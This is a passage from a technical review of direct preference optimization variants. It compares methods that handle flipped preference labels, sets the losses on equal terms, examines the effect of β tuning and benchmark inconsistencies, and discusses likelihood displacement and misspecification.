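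(2v − 1) · σ(ρ) · σ(−ρ) / [v · σ(ρ) + (1 − v) · σ(−ρ)].

Because v is inside the logarithm, it affects contradicted pairs much more than a pair weight would. At ρ = −2, a reliability of 0.75 cuts the factor from 0.88 to 0.17, while a pair weight of 0.75 would cut it only to 0.66.

If each pair had its own unconstrained v, training could set v to 0 wherever the label contradicts the model, treating that label as wrong. The model could even learn the opposite of every preference and fit the data equally well, with nearly all the labels treated as reversed. RW-DPO avoids this by starting from a DPO fit and penalising doubt about the labels.

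### The price of doubt

The price depends on u = −log v, which is 0 for a fully trusted label and grows as trust falls. It is

λu − u²/(2a) up to u = aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that.

Statisticians call this the minimax concave penalty. Its slope starts at λ, so even slight doubt is penalised, and v stays at exactly 1 unless the contradiction is strong enough to outweigh the penalty. The slope then falls to zero, which keeps the total penalty for a reversal (v = 0) finite. With a constant slope, as in the better-known lasso penalty, that total would be infinite.

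Two settings control the penalty. The cut c sets how strong a contradiction must be before v drops below 1, and it fixes λ = e^c − 1. The saturation weight, e^(−aλ), is the reliability below which further doubt adds no penalty.

Each round of RW-DPO updates the reliabilities, then trains the policy with the gradient factor above. Margins grow during training, so a fixed threshold would flag more and more pairs. RW-DPO therefore divides each reward margin by a robust standard deviation, 1.4826 times the median distance of the margins from their median. It doesn't subtract the mean, so a negative standardised margin z still means the policy contradicts the label.

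Let t = tanh(z/2), and let s be the penalty's slope at the current v, which is λ + log(v)/a or 0, whichever is larger. Replacing the penalty with its tangent at that point gives a closed-form update:

- If t ≥ 0, the new v is 1.
- If t < 0 and s > 0, the new v is s(1 − t)/(2|t|(1 + s)), or 1 if that is smaller.
- If t < 0 and s = 0, the new v is 0.

In the first round, v drops below 1 exactly when z < −c. Suppose a pair has z = −2 and one robust standard deviation equals 1, so ρ is also −2. The table shows this pair over two rounds, with its margin held fixed, under a small cut and under the settings Luo and colleagues used for their language model.

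| | Cut 0.25, saturation 0.3: v | Gradient factor | Cut 0.85, saturation 0.005: v | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 |
| After round 1 | 0.26 | −0.07 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| After round 2 | 0 | −0.12 | 0.64 | 0.07 |

The small cut reverses the label in two rounds. The language-model settings never reverse a label, because v can't fall below about 0.54 however strong the contradiction. At a cut of 0.85, reversal would need a saturation weight above 0.17. Even without reversal, v = 0.64 removes over 90% of this label's influence.

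### What one label can reveal

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any method. Suppose the true preference model is known, and the only question is whether the annotator's label came through correctly or reversed, with equal odds beforehand. For a pair with true margin d, the best possible test is wrong with probability

1/(1 + e^|d|).

That is 12% at d = 2 and 0.7% at d = 5. The reason is that under the Bradley–Terry model, 12% of raters at d = 2 honestly choose the answer with the lower reward, and their votes look exactly like flipped ones.

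Flips are usually less common than correct labels, so a label that contradicts the margin is weaker evidence of a flip. If 20% of labels are flipped, a label that contradicts a true margin of 2 is a flip 65% of the time. At a margin of 1, it is a flip only 40% of the time.

Finding every flip is harder still. For n pairs, the best tests will almost certainly find them all if every margin is a little above log n, which is about 10 for 20,000 pairs. At a margin of 10, a rater would choose the other answer about once in 22,000 comparisons. If a fixed share of pairs have moderate margins, the chance of finding all the flips goes to zero as the dataset grows. Real margins are probably far below 10. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers would fit a typical margin of about 1.1 if all their disagreement were honest.

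### What the consistency theorems assume

Luo and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, RW-DPO learns the right direction of preference and finds nearly all the flips, even if a fixed fraction of labels is wrong. The theorems make several assumptions:

- The reward margin is a linear function of a fixed number of bounded features.
- True margins grow faster than log n, with few pairs close to zero.
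- Each label is either fully reliable or fully reversed.
- The initial DPO fit already points in nearly the right direction.
- The cut shrinks towards zero, and each round trains the policy to its optimum.

Collecting more data doesn't make raters' preferences any clearer, so the assumption about margins is best read as describing data where most choices are obvious. The assumption about the initial fit rules out some systematic mistakes. For example, if enough annotators wrongly favour long answers, DPO may learn to favour them too, and RW-DPO would then estimate that those labels are probably right and the correct ones probably wrong.

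None of the experimental settings meets the main theorems' condition on the cut. An extension covers some fixed cuts that allow reversal, but not the settings used for the language model.

### Simulations with known flips

To measure errors exactly, Luo and colleagues simulated the linear model with 2,000 or 8,000 pairs and flipped 10–40% of the labels. The flips were random in one design and depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference in the other, as a biased annotator's mistakes might. The table gives the relative error in the estimated parameters and the angle in radians between the estimated and true directions. "One-rate likelihood" is the loss above with the same v for every pair.

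| Method | Random flips: error | Angle | Feature-dependent flips: error | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| rDPO | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.592 |
| One-rate likelihood | 0.385 | 0.374 | 0.530 | 0.571 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.394 | 0.377 | 0.536 | 0.577 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.526 | 0.566 |

RW-DPO had the lowest error in both designs, but its lead over the one-rate likelihood was tiny. The angles matter more for choosing between answers, because the ranking depends only on direction. Under random flips, RW-DPO barely improved on DPO's angle, and most of its gain came from undoing the shrinkage of the margins. With feature-dependent flips at a rate of 40%, no method recovered the direction.

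Separate reliabilities helped more when no labels were flipped. RW-DPO's error was then 0.178, close to DPO's 0.162, while the one-rate likelihood had an error of 0.311 because it still assumed that some labels were flipped.

Another design flipped 5–10% of the labels, all on pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button on an easy choice. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels, so 91% of its flags were right. PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flips but also 15% of the correct labels. An older method that drops the worst-fitting pairs did about as well as RW-DPO. It flagged 94% of the flips, and 95% of its flags were right.

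The simulations used clean validation labels to choose every method's settings. Developers with noisy data seldom have such labels, so all the methods probably performed close to their best.

### The language-model test

For the language-model test, Luo and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. They trained for two epochs (passes through the data) with three random seeds. The first 7% of updates used plain DPO. After that, they updated each batch's reliabilities when training reached that batch.

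The win rate compares each model's answers to 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts with those of DPO trained on the original labels for the same two epochs, as judged by Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model. A win rate of 50 means the model did as well as DPO trained without added label flips. Accuracy is the percentage of held-out pairs with unflipped labels that a model ranks correctly.

| Method | Win rate: no flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Accuracy: no flips | 30% |
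|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 66.7 | 65.3 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | – | 64.3 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | – | 66.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 65.1 | 61.2 |

Averaged over the three flip rates, RW-DPO won 54.1% of comparisons and PLC-DPO 54.0%, compared with 40.7% for DPO, 45.3% for rDPO and 36.8% for cDPO. rDPO and cDPO were given the true flip rate. RW-DPO's rise from 53.4% to 55.1% is within the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 2.9 points at a flip rate of 30%.

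As the flip rate rose, RW-DPO's accuracy at ranking answers fell by about 4 points, while its win rate held up. cDPO had the highest ranking accuracy but produced the worst answers. Ignoring wrong labels should have protected both accuracy and win rate, so something else probably contributed to the win rates.

The results may differ because some methods move the model further than others. DPO seems to have been undertrained, since a second epoch on the original labels raised its win rate from 37.8 to 50.0. rDPO, which enlarges the updates, beat DPO, and cDPO, which shrinks them, did worse. Doubting contradicted labels also removes pairs that limit the margins, and Luo and colleagues note that this makes the margins grow. Training DPO for longer, or with a higher learning rate, would test this explanation.

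Robustness also depended on training length. After one epoch, RW-DPO's win rate against the same two-epoch baseline fell from 48.8% with no flipped labels to 31.6% with 30% of labels flipped, a larger drop than DPO's.

RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the unflipped ones. When 20% of labels were flipped, 40% of those it flagged had actually been flipped, which is twice the share expected from random flagging but far below the share in the simulations. Luo and colleagues regard softening as the cautious choice when flags are this uncertain.

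They also measured how much of each method's total correction fell on flipped pairs. At a flip rate of 20%, the share was 43% for RW-DPO and 20% for PLC-DPO, which is no better than chance. But they recorded RW-DPO's corrections during the second epoch and recalculated PLC-DPO's from the finished model, which had already trained on every wrong label twice. *PLC-DPO* reports much better targeting in its own runs, with an average flip score of 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest.

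### Discarding, softening and reversing

PLC-DPO, from August 2026, can reverse labels. It standardises each pair's reward margin using a running mean and standard deviation, then splits the pair among three states. The "clean" share trains with DPO's loss, the "flip" share with the same loss but the label reversed, and the "tie" share with a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. When no state dominates, a gate mixes in ordinary DPO.

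Because PLC-DPO subtracts the mean margin, it may partly reverse a label that the policy agrees with. For example, if the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 1 gets a negative score. RW-DPO leaves such a pair unchanged.

It is unclear whether reversing labels is necessary. In an ablation on the original UltraFeedback labels, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO fell from 59.0% to 51.6% without the flip state, which reverses labels, and to 57.6% without the tie state. This suggested that reversal was essential, but RW-DPO later matched PLC-DPO without reversing any labels. The two tests used different amounts of training, so their results may not conflict.

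ROPO discards labels and also softens them. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, alternate between training the policy and removing a fixed share of pairs with the highest losses. They sample new answers to make up for information lost with the discarded prompts. During training, the gradient factor is

[4α/(1 + α)²] · σ(−ρ) · [1 + α · σ(ρ)],

where a larger α softens contradicted labels more. Filtering can be costly when the labels are good. On a dataset called Nectar-60k, *PLC-DPO* found that ROPO won only 25.9% of comparisons with DPO when both used the original labels, but 69.3% when 30% of the labels were flipped.

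R3M, introduced by Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, only reduces the influence of suspicious labels. It adds a shift δ to the reward margin of each suspicious pair and a penalty of λδ to the loss. The best shift raises a low margin to log(1/λ − 1), where the gradient factor is λ, so R3M amounts to DPO with its gradient factor capped at λ. With Llama-2-7B on Anthropic-HH, R3M beat the fine-tuned starting model in 64.1% of comparisons, against 59.9% for DPO. Its theory requires the share of wrong labels to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, which Luo and colleagues consider unrealistic.

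Hölder-DPO reduces a label's influence on training to almost zero when the model strongly contradicts that label. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, replace the KL divergence behind DPO's loss with one that multiplies this influence by σ(ρ)^γ. They say that no earlier variant makes the influence vanish, but Dr. DPO's loss, as they print it, multiplies the gradient by σ(ρ)^(1/β′), which also goes to zero. After training, developers can rank labels by the probability the model gives them and remove the least likely ones. The theory assumes that the true model gives flipped labels almost no probability, but at a true margin of 1 it would give them 27%.

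The table compares the gradient factors of four of these methods with DPO's. It uses the illustrative values α = 10 for ROPO, λ = 0.3 for R3M and γ = 1 for Hölder-DPO. For Hölder-DPO, it shows only the part of the factor that depends on the label. For RW-DPO, it uses the method's language-model settings and assumes that v has settled and the robust standard deviation is 1.

| Method | ρ = 0 | ρ = −2 | ρ = −5 |
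|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| ROPO, before filtering | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R3M | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| RW-DPO | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.001 |

Of the four methods, only RW-DPO both treats an undecided pair exactly as DPO does and nearly eliminates the influence of a strongly contradicted pair.

Two other methods predict a label's reliability from the features of its pair. One of them, FA-DPO, from 2026, uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that each label was flipped. According to Luo and colleagues, FA-DPO can reverse labels but is consistent only if the regression has the right form.

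Meta-reweighted DPO (July 2026) trains a small network to set a positive weight for each pair from its two implicit rewards. These weights can reduce a label's influence but not reverse the label. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* proves that ideal weights would recover the margin that clean labels give. For example, if 90% of careful annotators prefer an answer and 20% of labels are flipped, labels favouring that answer need 3.2 times the weight of labels against it.

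Finding those weights would ordinarily require some clean labels. The method instead translates prompts into Chinese and back, then adjusts the network so that the policy's preferences are the same for the original and back-translated prompts. This rewards consistent preferences even when they are wrong, so a policy that always favours longer answers could score well.

### Mistakes and minority views

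A label that the policy contradicts may record a real minority view instead of a mistake, and softening alone can erase that view. Suppose 80% of raters honestly prefer one kind of answer across many similar pairs. DPO's margin settles at 1.39, which reflects the split. If the robust standard deviation is 1, RW-DPO's language-model settings lower the minority's reliability to about 0.75 and leave the majority's at 1. Balancing the two sides at any margin would require a minority reliability above 0.83, so the margin keeps growing as long as training continues, just as it would if all the raters agreed.

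Tests with random flips can't detect this harm because they treat every original label as correct and every flipped label as an error. They also spread the flips evenly over all topics, while minority views tend to cluster on particular questions and among particular people. Some of the unflipped labels that RW-DPO flagged may have been mistakes and others honest dissent, but the experiment doesn't show which were which.

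The papers treat disagreement among annotators differently. Bukharin and colleagues count an annotator's personal bias as a form of corruption, so their method is meant to reduce its influence. RW-DPO allows for ties and partly reliable labels, but Luo and colleagues leave the theory of both for future work. They also note that a single label can't determine an intermediate reliability without repeated annotations or further structure.

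The tie state in PLC-DPO is meant to stop training from imposing a strong preference where people disagree. *PLC-DPO* tests it on MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgments per pair. The average tie share was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for pairs on which annotators disagreed and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. These averages rise in the expected order, and the large sample makes the differences between them statistically clear. But the differences are so small that a divided pair gets almost the same treatment as a unanimous one. The test also doesn't show how often the flip state reverses a minority's votes.

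Several labels per pair would help to separate random mistakes from stable differences of opinion, because other raters are unlikely to repeat a random mistake, while a view held by 20% of them should keep appearing. Knowing who gave each label would also help. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method, uses the same likelihood as RW-DPO but with one reliability per annotator. A careless annotator's labels should contradict the model's predictions on every topic, while those of someone with a minority view should do so mainly on the topics where that view matters. To capture this difference, each annotator's reliability would also have to vary by topic. Developers would still have to decide whether the policy should follow the majority or, as in Soft Preference Learning, preserve some of the disagreement.

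## Comparing the variants on equal terms

Most of the variants look more alike when written in the common form, −w · log σ(ρ − m), than they do in their own papers. The table lists each method's β, target margin and pair weight, and anything else it needs beyond the preference pairs and the reference model.

| Method | β | Target margin m | Pair weight w | Extra information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
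| DPO | β | 0 | 1 | none |
| H-DPO, SPL, EntroPO | κβ | (1 − κ)β · Δ_ref | 1 | none |
| SimPO | β/length | γ | 1 | none |
| AlphaDPO | β/length | γ + α · M* | 1 | none |
| γ-PO | as in DPO or SimPO | larger for clear pairs, γ on average | 1 | none |
| AMaPO | β/length | above β for pairs below the batch mean, otherwise 0 | 1 | none |
| β-DPO | set for each batch | 0 | 1 | none |
| ODPO | β | rises with the gap in scores | 1 | ratings or a reward model |
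| DPO-PoP | β | the model's margin on a weaker pair | 1 | comparisons of preference strength |
| MADPO | β | 0 | σ(c · h)/σ(h), or 1 | reward model |
| Additive uncertainty penalty | β | u_l − u_w | 1 | ensemble |
| Multiplicative uncertainty penalty | aβ for the chosen answer, bβ for the rejected | 0 | 1 | ensemble |
| TUR-DPO | β | −γ · (R_w − R_l) | 1.2/(1 + ū), capped | reasoning graphs and a verifier |
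| Dr. DPO | β | 0 | σ(ρ)^(1/β′), rescaled | none |
| cDPO | β | 0 | 1 − ε(1 + e^ρ) | flip rate |
| rDPO | β | 0 | 1 + ε(1 + e^ρ)/(1 − 2ε) | flip rate |
| DPO-PRO | β | 0 | 1 − (1 − q ± s)(1 + e^ρ) | soft labels |
| RW-DPO | β | 0 | (2v − 1)σ(ρ)/[vσ(ρ) + (1 − v)σ(−ρ)] | none |

The losses of cDPO, rDPO, DPO-PRO and RW-DPO don't fit the form directly, so the table gives the weight that reproduces each gradient. For DPO-PRO, the sign is plus when ρ is positive and minus when it is negative. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) classifies the standard methods differently, by preference model, type of regularisation, need for a reference model and kind of data. That scheme would put most of these variants in the same category as DPO.

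cDPO does little against wrong labels because it mostly cuts the updates on pairs that the model already ranks as the label does. Written as a weight, cDPO with ε = 0.2 gives 0.79 to a pair at ρ = −3 and 0.26 to one at ρ = 1. RW-DPO instead cuts the updates on pairs where the model and the label conflict.

The methods marked "none" use only the labels, the answers and the two models' probabilities. AMaPO and RW-DPO treat a negative margin in opposite ways. Which treatment is right depends on how many of the labels on those pairs are wrong, and neither method can check this independently.

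### Eight losses with the same tuning

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled comparison to find which method works best for a developer who can't do much tuning. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, they trained Phi-3 Medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, with DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, which is DPO with each log-ratio divided by the answer's length. The three methods were nearly level at their best settings. A reward model scored SimPO's answers above DPO's in 51.1% of comparisons and below them in 47.5%. With each method at its 75th-percentile setting, DPO won only 44.3% of comparisons with SimPO.

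DPO looked more fragile than SimPO, but it was tested over a wider range of β, and a wider range contains more bad settings. DPO's values ran from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's ran from 1 to 2.5, close to the values its developers recommend.

The most careful comparison so far is *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026). They compared eight losses, using the same fine-tuned starting model and the same pairs for each, and tuned each one separately. In most setups they tried at least six values of β and up to four learning rates per method, and the whole project took about 651 GPU-days. Of the methods in the table above, they tested only DPO and SimPO.

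The comparison covers two types of loss. Pairwise losses, such as DPO's, depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Pointwise losses separately push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, as in −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l), and keep doing so even when the gap is wide. The table shows Arena-Hard win rates for Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, and average accuracy on six mathematics tests for two Qwen2.5 models, all in percent.

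| Loss | Type | Arena-Hard, 8B | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | – | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
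| ASFT | pointwise | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On Arena-Hard and on mathematics at 14 billion parameters, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones. If the type of loss made no difference, the chance of such a clean split in the predicted direction would be 1 in 70, because there are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. The split disappeared on easy summaries, where seven of the eight methods won over 90% of comparisons, and it was unclear for a 3-billion-parameter chat model.

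Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared pairwise and pointwise losses that use the same score. With the score from AlphaPO (a different method from AlphaDPO), the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 31.6% with a pairwise loss and 29.2% with a pointwise one. Their explanation is that a model learns to score all answers to some prompts high and all answers to others low, and that pointwise losses use capacity to remove this bias even though it doesn't affect which answer ranks first.

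All the variants in the first table except the multiplicative uncertainty penalty are pairwise, so on this account they should perform about as well as DPO. The multiplicative penalty is not pairwise because, when a and b differ, raising both answers' implicit rewards by the same amount changes its loss.

Among the pairwise losses, SimPO did best on Arena-Hard and worst on mathematics at both sizes. The Arena-Hard intervals, about ±2 points, overlap, but on mathematics the 14-billion-parameter SimPO model scored 1.3 points below DPO, several times the variation between seeds. On the same data, the best ratio of γ to β was 0.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.05 for the 14-billion one, although the search at 7 billion didn't include values that low. This difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that a particular margin is right for a given set of preferences.

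### How much depends on β

Tuning β made a bigger difference than choosing among the pairwise losses. ASFT and ORPO originally had no β. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 for ORPO.

DPO's best β was 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Mistral 7B. The smallest β listed for DPO in either the AlphaDPO or the γ-PO paper is 0.01. Those papers trained instruction-tuned models on the models' own answers, so their best β may have been higher. But their tables don't show whether a lower β would have improved DPO, and beating a badly tuned DPO is weak evidence that a variant is better.

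Such a small β also changes how DPO weights pairs. Suppose training has moved the log-odds between two answers by 100 relative to the reference model. At β = 0.1 the margin is 10, and the pair contributes almost nothing to the gradient if its label is correct. At β = 0.003 the margin is 0.3 and the gradient factor is 0.43, only slightly below the initial 0.5. If the label were reversed, the factor would be 0.57. DPO's tendency to concentrate on pairs that contradict the model, which many of the variants try to correct, almost vanishes at the setting that worked best here. But target margins have a stronger effect, because a margin of 1 now requires a shift of over 300 in log-odds.

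### Twenty variants on school mathematics

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, went for breadth instead. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with 20 losses, five seeds each, on pairs from the model's own attempts at GSM8K problems. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. After correction for multiple comparisons, no variant was significantly better and only SimPO was significantly different, at 38.2%. Conservative DPO scored 50.7%, a distributionally robust version 50.9%, FocalPO 47.0% and β-DPO 45.8%. (The "ODPO" in Li's table is Online DPO, not the offset method.)

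Li's experiment is too weak to support the conclusion that developers can safely use plain DPO. DPO's variation between seeds was 2.3 points, and a variant with the same variation would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected test. ORPO's difference of 4.1 points didn't pass, and most of the variants' papers report gains of only one to three points. A bug also left 12 of the 20 methods with identical final losses for all five seeds, so it's unclear what the reported variation measures.

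SimPO's result reflects its settings more than the method itself. Li ran every method at default values, which for SimPO were β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. These set a target difference of 5 in average log-probability, so to reach it, the model must make the chosen answer's tokens typically about 150 times as likely as the rejected answer's. The settings Meng and colleagues recommend require a ratio closer to 1.65. Because Li's target is so far out of reach, the updates hardly shrink as the model learns a pair.

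At 7 billion parameters, though, SimPO came first with the same settings, scoring 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. Some of its lead over other methods comes from answer format, because Li's strict marking accepts only answers in the expected form. Under more flexible marking, SimPO's score falls to about 81% and that of plain fine-tuning rises from 76% to about 80%. Li also found more broadly that rankings at 3 billion parameters or fewer don't predict those at 7 billion, so methods tested only on small models may compare differently at that size. DPO-PoP's main results come from a 3-billion-parameter model, RW-DPO's from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the uncertainty penalties' from GPT-2.

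The gap between the best and worst of five losses also shrank from 19 points on GSM8K to at most 0.5 points on the harder MATH problems. This may mean only that none of the trained models had learned much beyond the training task.

### The same baseline in two papers

The AlphaDPO and γ-PO papers allow another check, because both report DPO and SimPO results for the same models. The papers share three authors, and their setups are unusually close. Both start from the same instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, use prompts from UltraFeedback, rank the model's own answers with ArmoRM, and train for one epoch with a batch size of 128. They also list the same three values of β for DPO and use the SimPO team's settings for generating text. One difference is that Wu and colleagues used the SimPO team's published pairs for the v0.2 setting, while Sun and colleagues generated their own.

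Here are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the AlphaDPO paper's figure first and the γ-PO paper's second. The AlphaDPO paper's Llama figures are for v0.2. The two papers used different preference pairs for Mistral.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0 / 28.2 | 51.9 / 46.8 | 55.6 / 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.0 / 21.3 | 20.3 / 22.5 | 30.2 / 29.3 |
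| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 / 50.2 | 70.4 / 67.8 | 72.4 / 70.9 |

DPO's score on Llama differs by 5.1 points between the two papers. If each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, the difference has a standard error of at most about 2.1, and less in practice because both papers used the same 805 prompts. Random variation in the choice of prompts therefore doesn't explain the gap.

The first column is more informative because neither team had trained those models. The same Llama model scored 28.2% in the γ-PO paper and 24.0% in the other, so part of the disagreement must come from the evaluation. Sun and colleagues warn that scores depend on details such as the version of the AlpacaEval software. But a different version can't simply have raised or lowered every score, since the γ-PO paper reports a higher score for the starting Llama model and a lower one for DPO. DPO's gain over the starting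 model was 18.6 points in the γ-PO paper and 27.9 in the other.

Across the table, the two papers' figures differ by an average of 2.4 points, which is more than the average of 1.7 points by which AlphaDPO and γ-SimPO beat SimPO for the same three models. Comparing AlphaDPO's 58.7% with γ-SimPO's 55.4% is therefore close to meaningless. Comparisons within one paper are safer, since every method there should use the same software and data, but even within the AlphaDPO paper, DPO's score in the v0.2 setting is 51.9% in the main results and 51.1% in an appendix.

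Sun and colleagues also ran several variants of DPO side by side, which few papers do. They label one of them rDPO, but the formula in their main text is for cDPO, so the table calls it cDPO. The scores are again length-controlled win rates.

| Model | DPO | cDPO | β-DPO | γ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46.8 | 47.8 | 48.2 | 47.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.8 | 68.2 | 68.0 | 70.6 |
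| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3 | 34.1 | 32.4 | 34.4 |

All three variants beat DPO on all four models, by between 0.1 and 2.8 points, but tuning alone could produce much of this pattern. cDPO with ε = 0.01, one of the listed values, is almost the same method as DPO. Tuning cDPO therefore amounts to tuning DPO with extra attempts, and the best score tends to rise with the number of attempts.

The search ranges in the AlphaDPO paper show roughly how large this effect could be. Counting learning rates, they allow 12 settings for DPO and 96 for AlphaDPO. If every setting were equally good and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 12 would be expected to score 1.6 points above average, and the best of 96 would be expected to score 2.5 above. AlphaDPO would then lead by 0.9 points without being any better. The real effect is probably smaller, since runs with similar settings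 tend to get similar scores, and it depends on whether the researchers chose settings by their benchmark scores. SimPO's listed ranges also allow 96 settings, so this effect doesn't explain AlphaDPO's lead over SimPO.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Nearly every variant of DPO shares some of its problems. One is likelihood displacement, in which training makes the chosen answer less likely. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 10 and that of the rejected answer by 40. With β = 0.1, the reward margin rises to 3 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.05, even though the chosen answer is about 22,000 times less likely than before.

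When training lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, that probability has to go to other texts, and the loss doesn't control which. For example, if a pair contains a polite and a curt refusal of a harmful request, training could make both less likely, and some of their probability could go to answers that comply.

A single training step shows how this happens. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. DPO moves the model's parameters in the direction g_w − g_l. For a small step, the chosen answer's log-probability then changes in proportion to

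‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l,

which is negative when g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². That can happen when the answers share much of their wording and the rejected one has the larger gradient. If the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 0.2 units and the rejected answer's by 2.8. The margin grows by 2.6.

In the common form, m, w and β change only the size of this step for a given pair. Most of the variants therefore can't fix the problem, but they can reduce it by training less on the pairs where it occurs, or worsen it by training more on them. cDPO limits the problem by stopping early. Larger target margins make it worse, as Meng and colleagues found when they raised SimPO's γ.

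A few methods do change the direction:

- Dividing by length, as SimPO, AlphaDPO and AMaPO do, shrinks the longer answer's gradient. If the rejected answer in the example is twice as long as the chosen one, the chosen answer becomes more likely. If the chosen answer is the longer one, its probability falls faster relative to the size of the step.
- The multiplicative uncertainty penalty favours the chosen answer's gradient when that answer is the more uncertain of the two, and does the opposite otherwise.
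- TDPO2 adds a gradient that keeps the policy close to the reference model on rejected answers.

A more direct remedy is to add a term for the chosen answer alone. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) tests a correction of this kind, called RC, with several losses. On Mistral-7B, RC raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4% but left SimPO's unchanged at 36.4%. DPO gained so much because it did so badly without the correction. It scored 22.7% on ARC, where most questions have four choices and guessing gives about 25%, yet its GSM8K score of 37.6% was as good as SimPO's. On a second model, uncorrected DPO averaged 44.8% and SimPO 45.5%. DPO's low average on Mistral therefore looks more like one run that went wrong than the usual effect of displacement.

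Raising the chosen answer's probability doesn't always help either. ORPO, which includes a fine-tuning term on the chosen answer, had the highest average among Li's 20 variants. But when Gorbatovski and colleagues ran ORPO on an already fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 13.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with that term and 24.1% without it. If the chosen answers are no better than what the model already writes, making them somewhat less probable may be harmless or even useful.

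### When the policy can't represent the reward

Another shared problem is that DPO's equivalence with RLHF assumes a policy flexible enough to match any reward, but a real network can't adjust the probability of every answer independently. Statisticians call a method misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of models it can fit. The result can then depend on which pairs are in the data, even with unlimited data and honest labels.

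Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a good long one with a reward of 2, a short one with a reward of 0 and a bad long one with a reward of −2. The reference model gives them probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40% respectively, so the average reward of a long answer is −1.2. If the policy can only make long answers more or less likely as a group, and β = 1, the best available policy under the RLHF objective cuts their share from 50% to 23%.

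Now suppose that 80% of the preference pairs compare the good long answer with the short one, and the other 20% compare the bad long answer with the short one. About 73% of the labels favour a long answer. DPO raises the share of long answers to 73%, and the average reward falls from −0.60 to −0.87 even though no label was flipped.

None of the variants is designed for this. Methods that down-weight suspect labels would down-weight the wrong ones here, because the labels against long answers are in the minority. Strength-based margins don't help, because the gap is 2 in both kinds of pair. Data that match what the model writes would help. The reference model writes the bad long answer four times as often as the good one, and if the pairs had the same proportions, DPO would cut the share of long answers to 27%, close to the RLHF result. Weights could in principle achieve the same, but they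 would have to correct for how often each answer appears in the data, and the weights in the first table depend on other things.

Real networks are far more flexible than this one, so the example shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it occurs. It also suggests one reason why the choice of pairs in *ActiveUltraFeedback* mattered so much more than the choice of loss usually does.

### Safety, scale and use

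Most of the scores in these comparisons measure whether a model judge prefers an answer or whether a mathematical answer is correct. They don't measure how often a model refuses a harmful request, refuses a harmless one, or complies with an adversarial prompt. The AlphaDPO paper presents its method as a step towards safer AI systems, but its evidence comes from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge that UltraFeedback falls short on safety issues such as toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and robustness to adversarial inputs.

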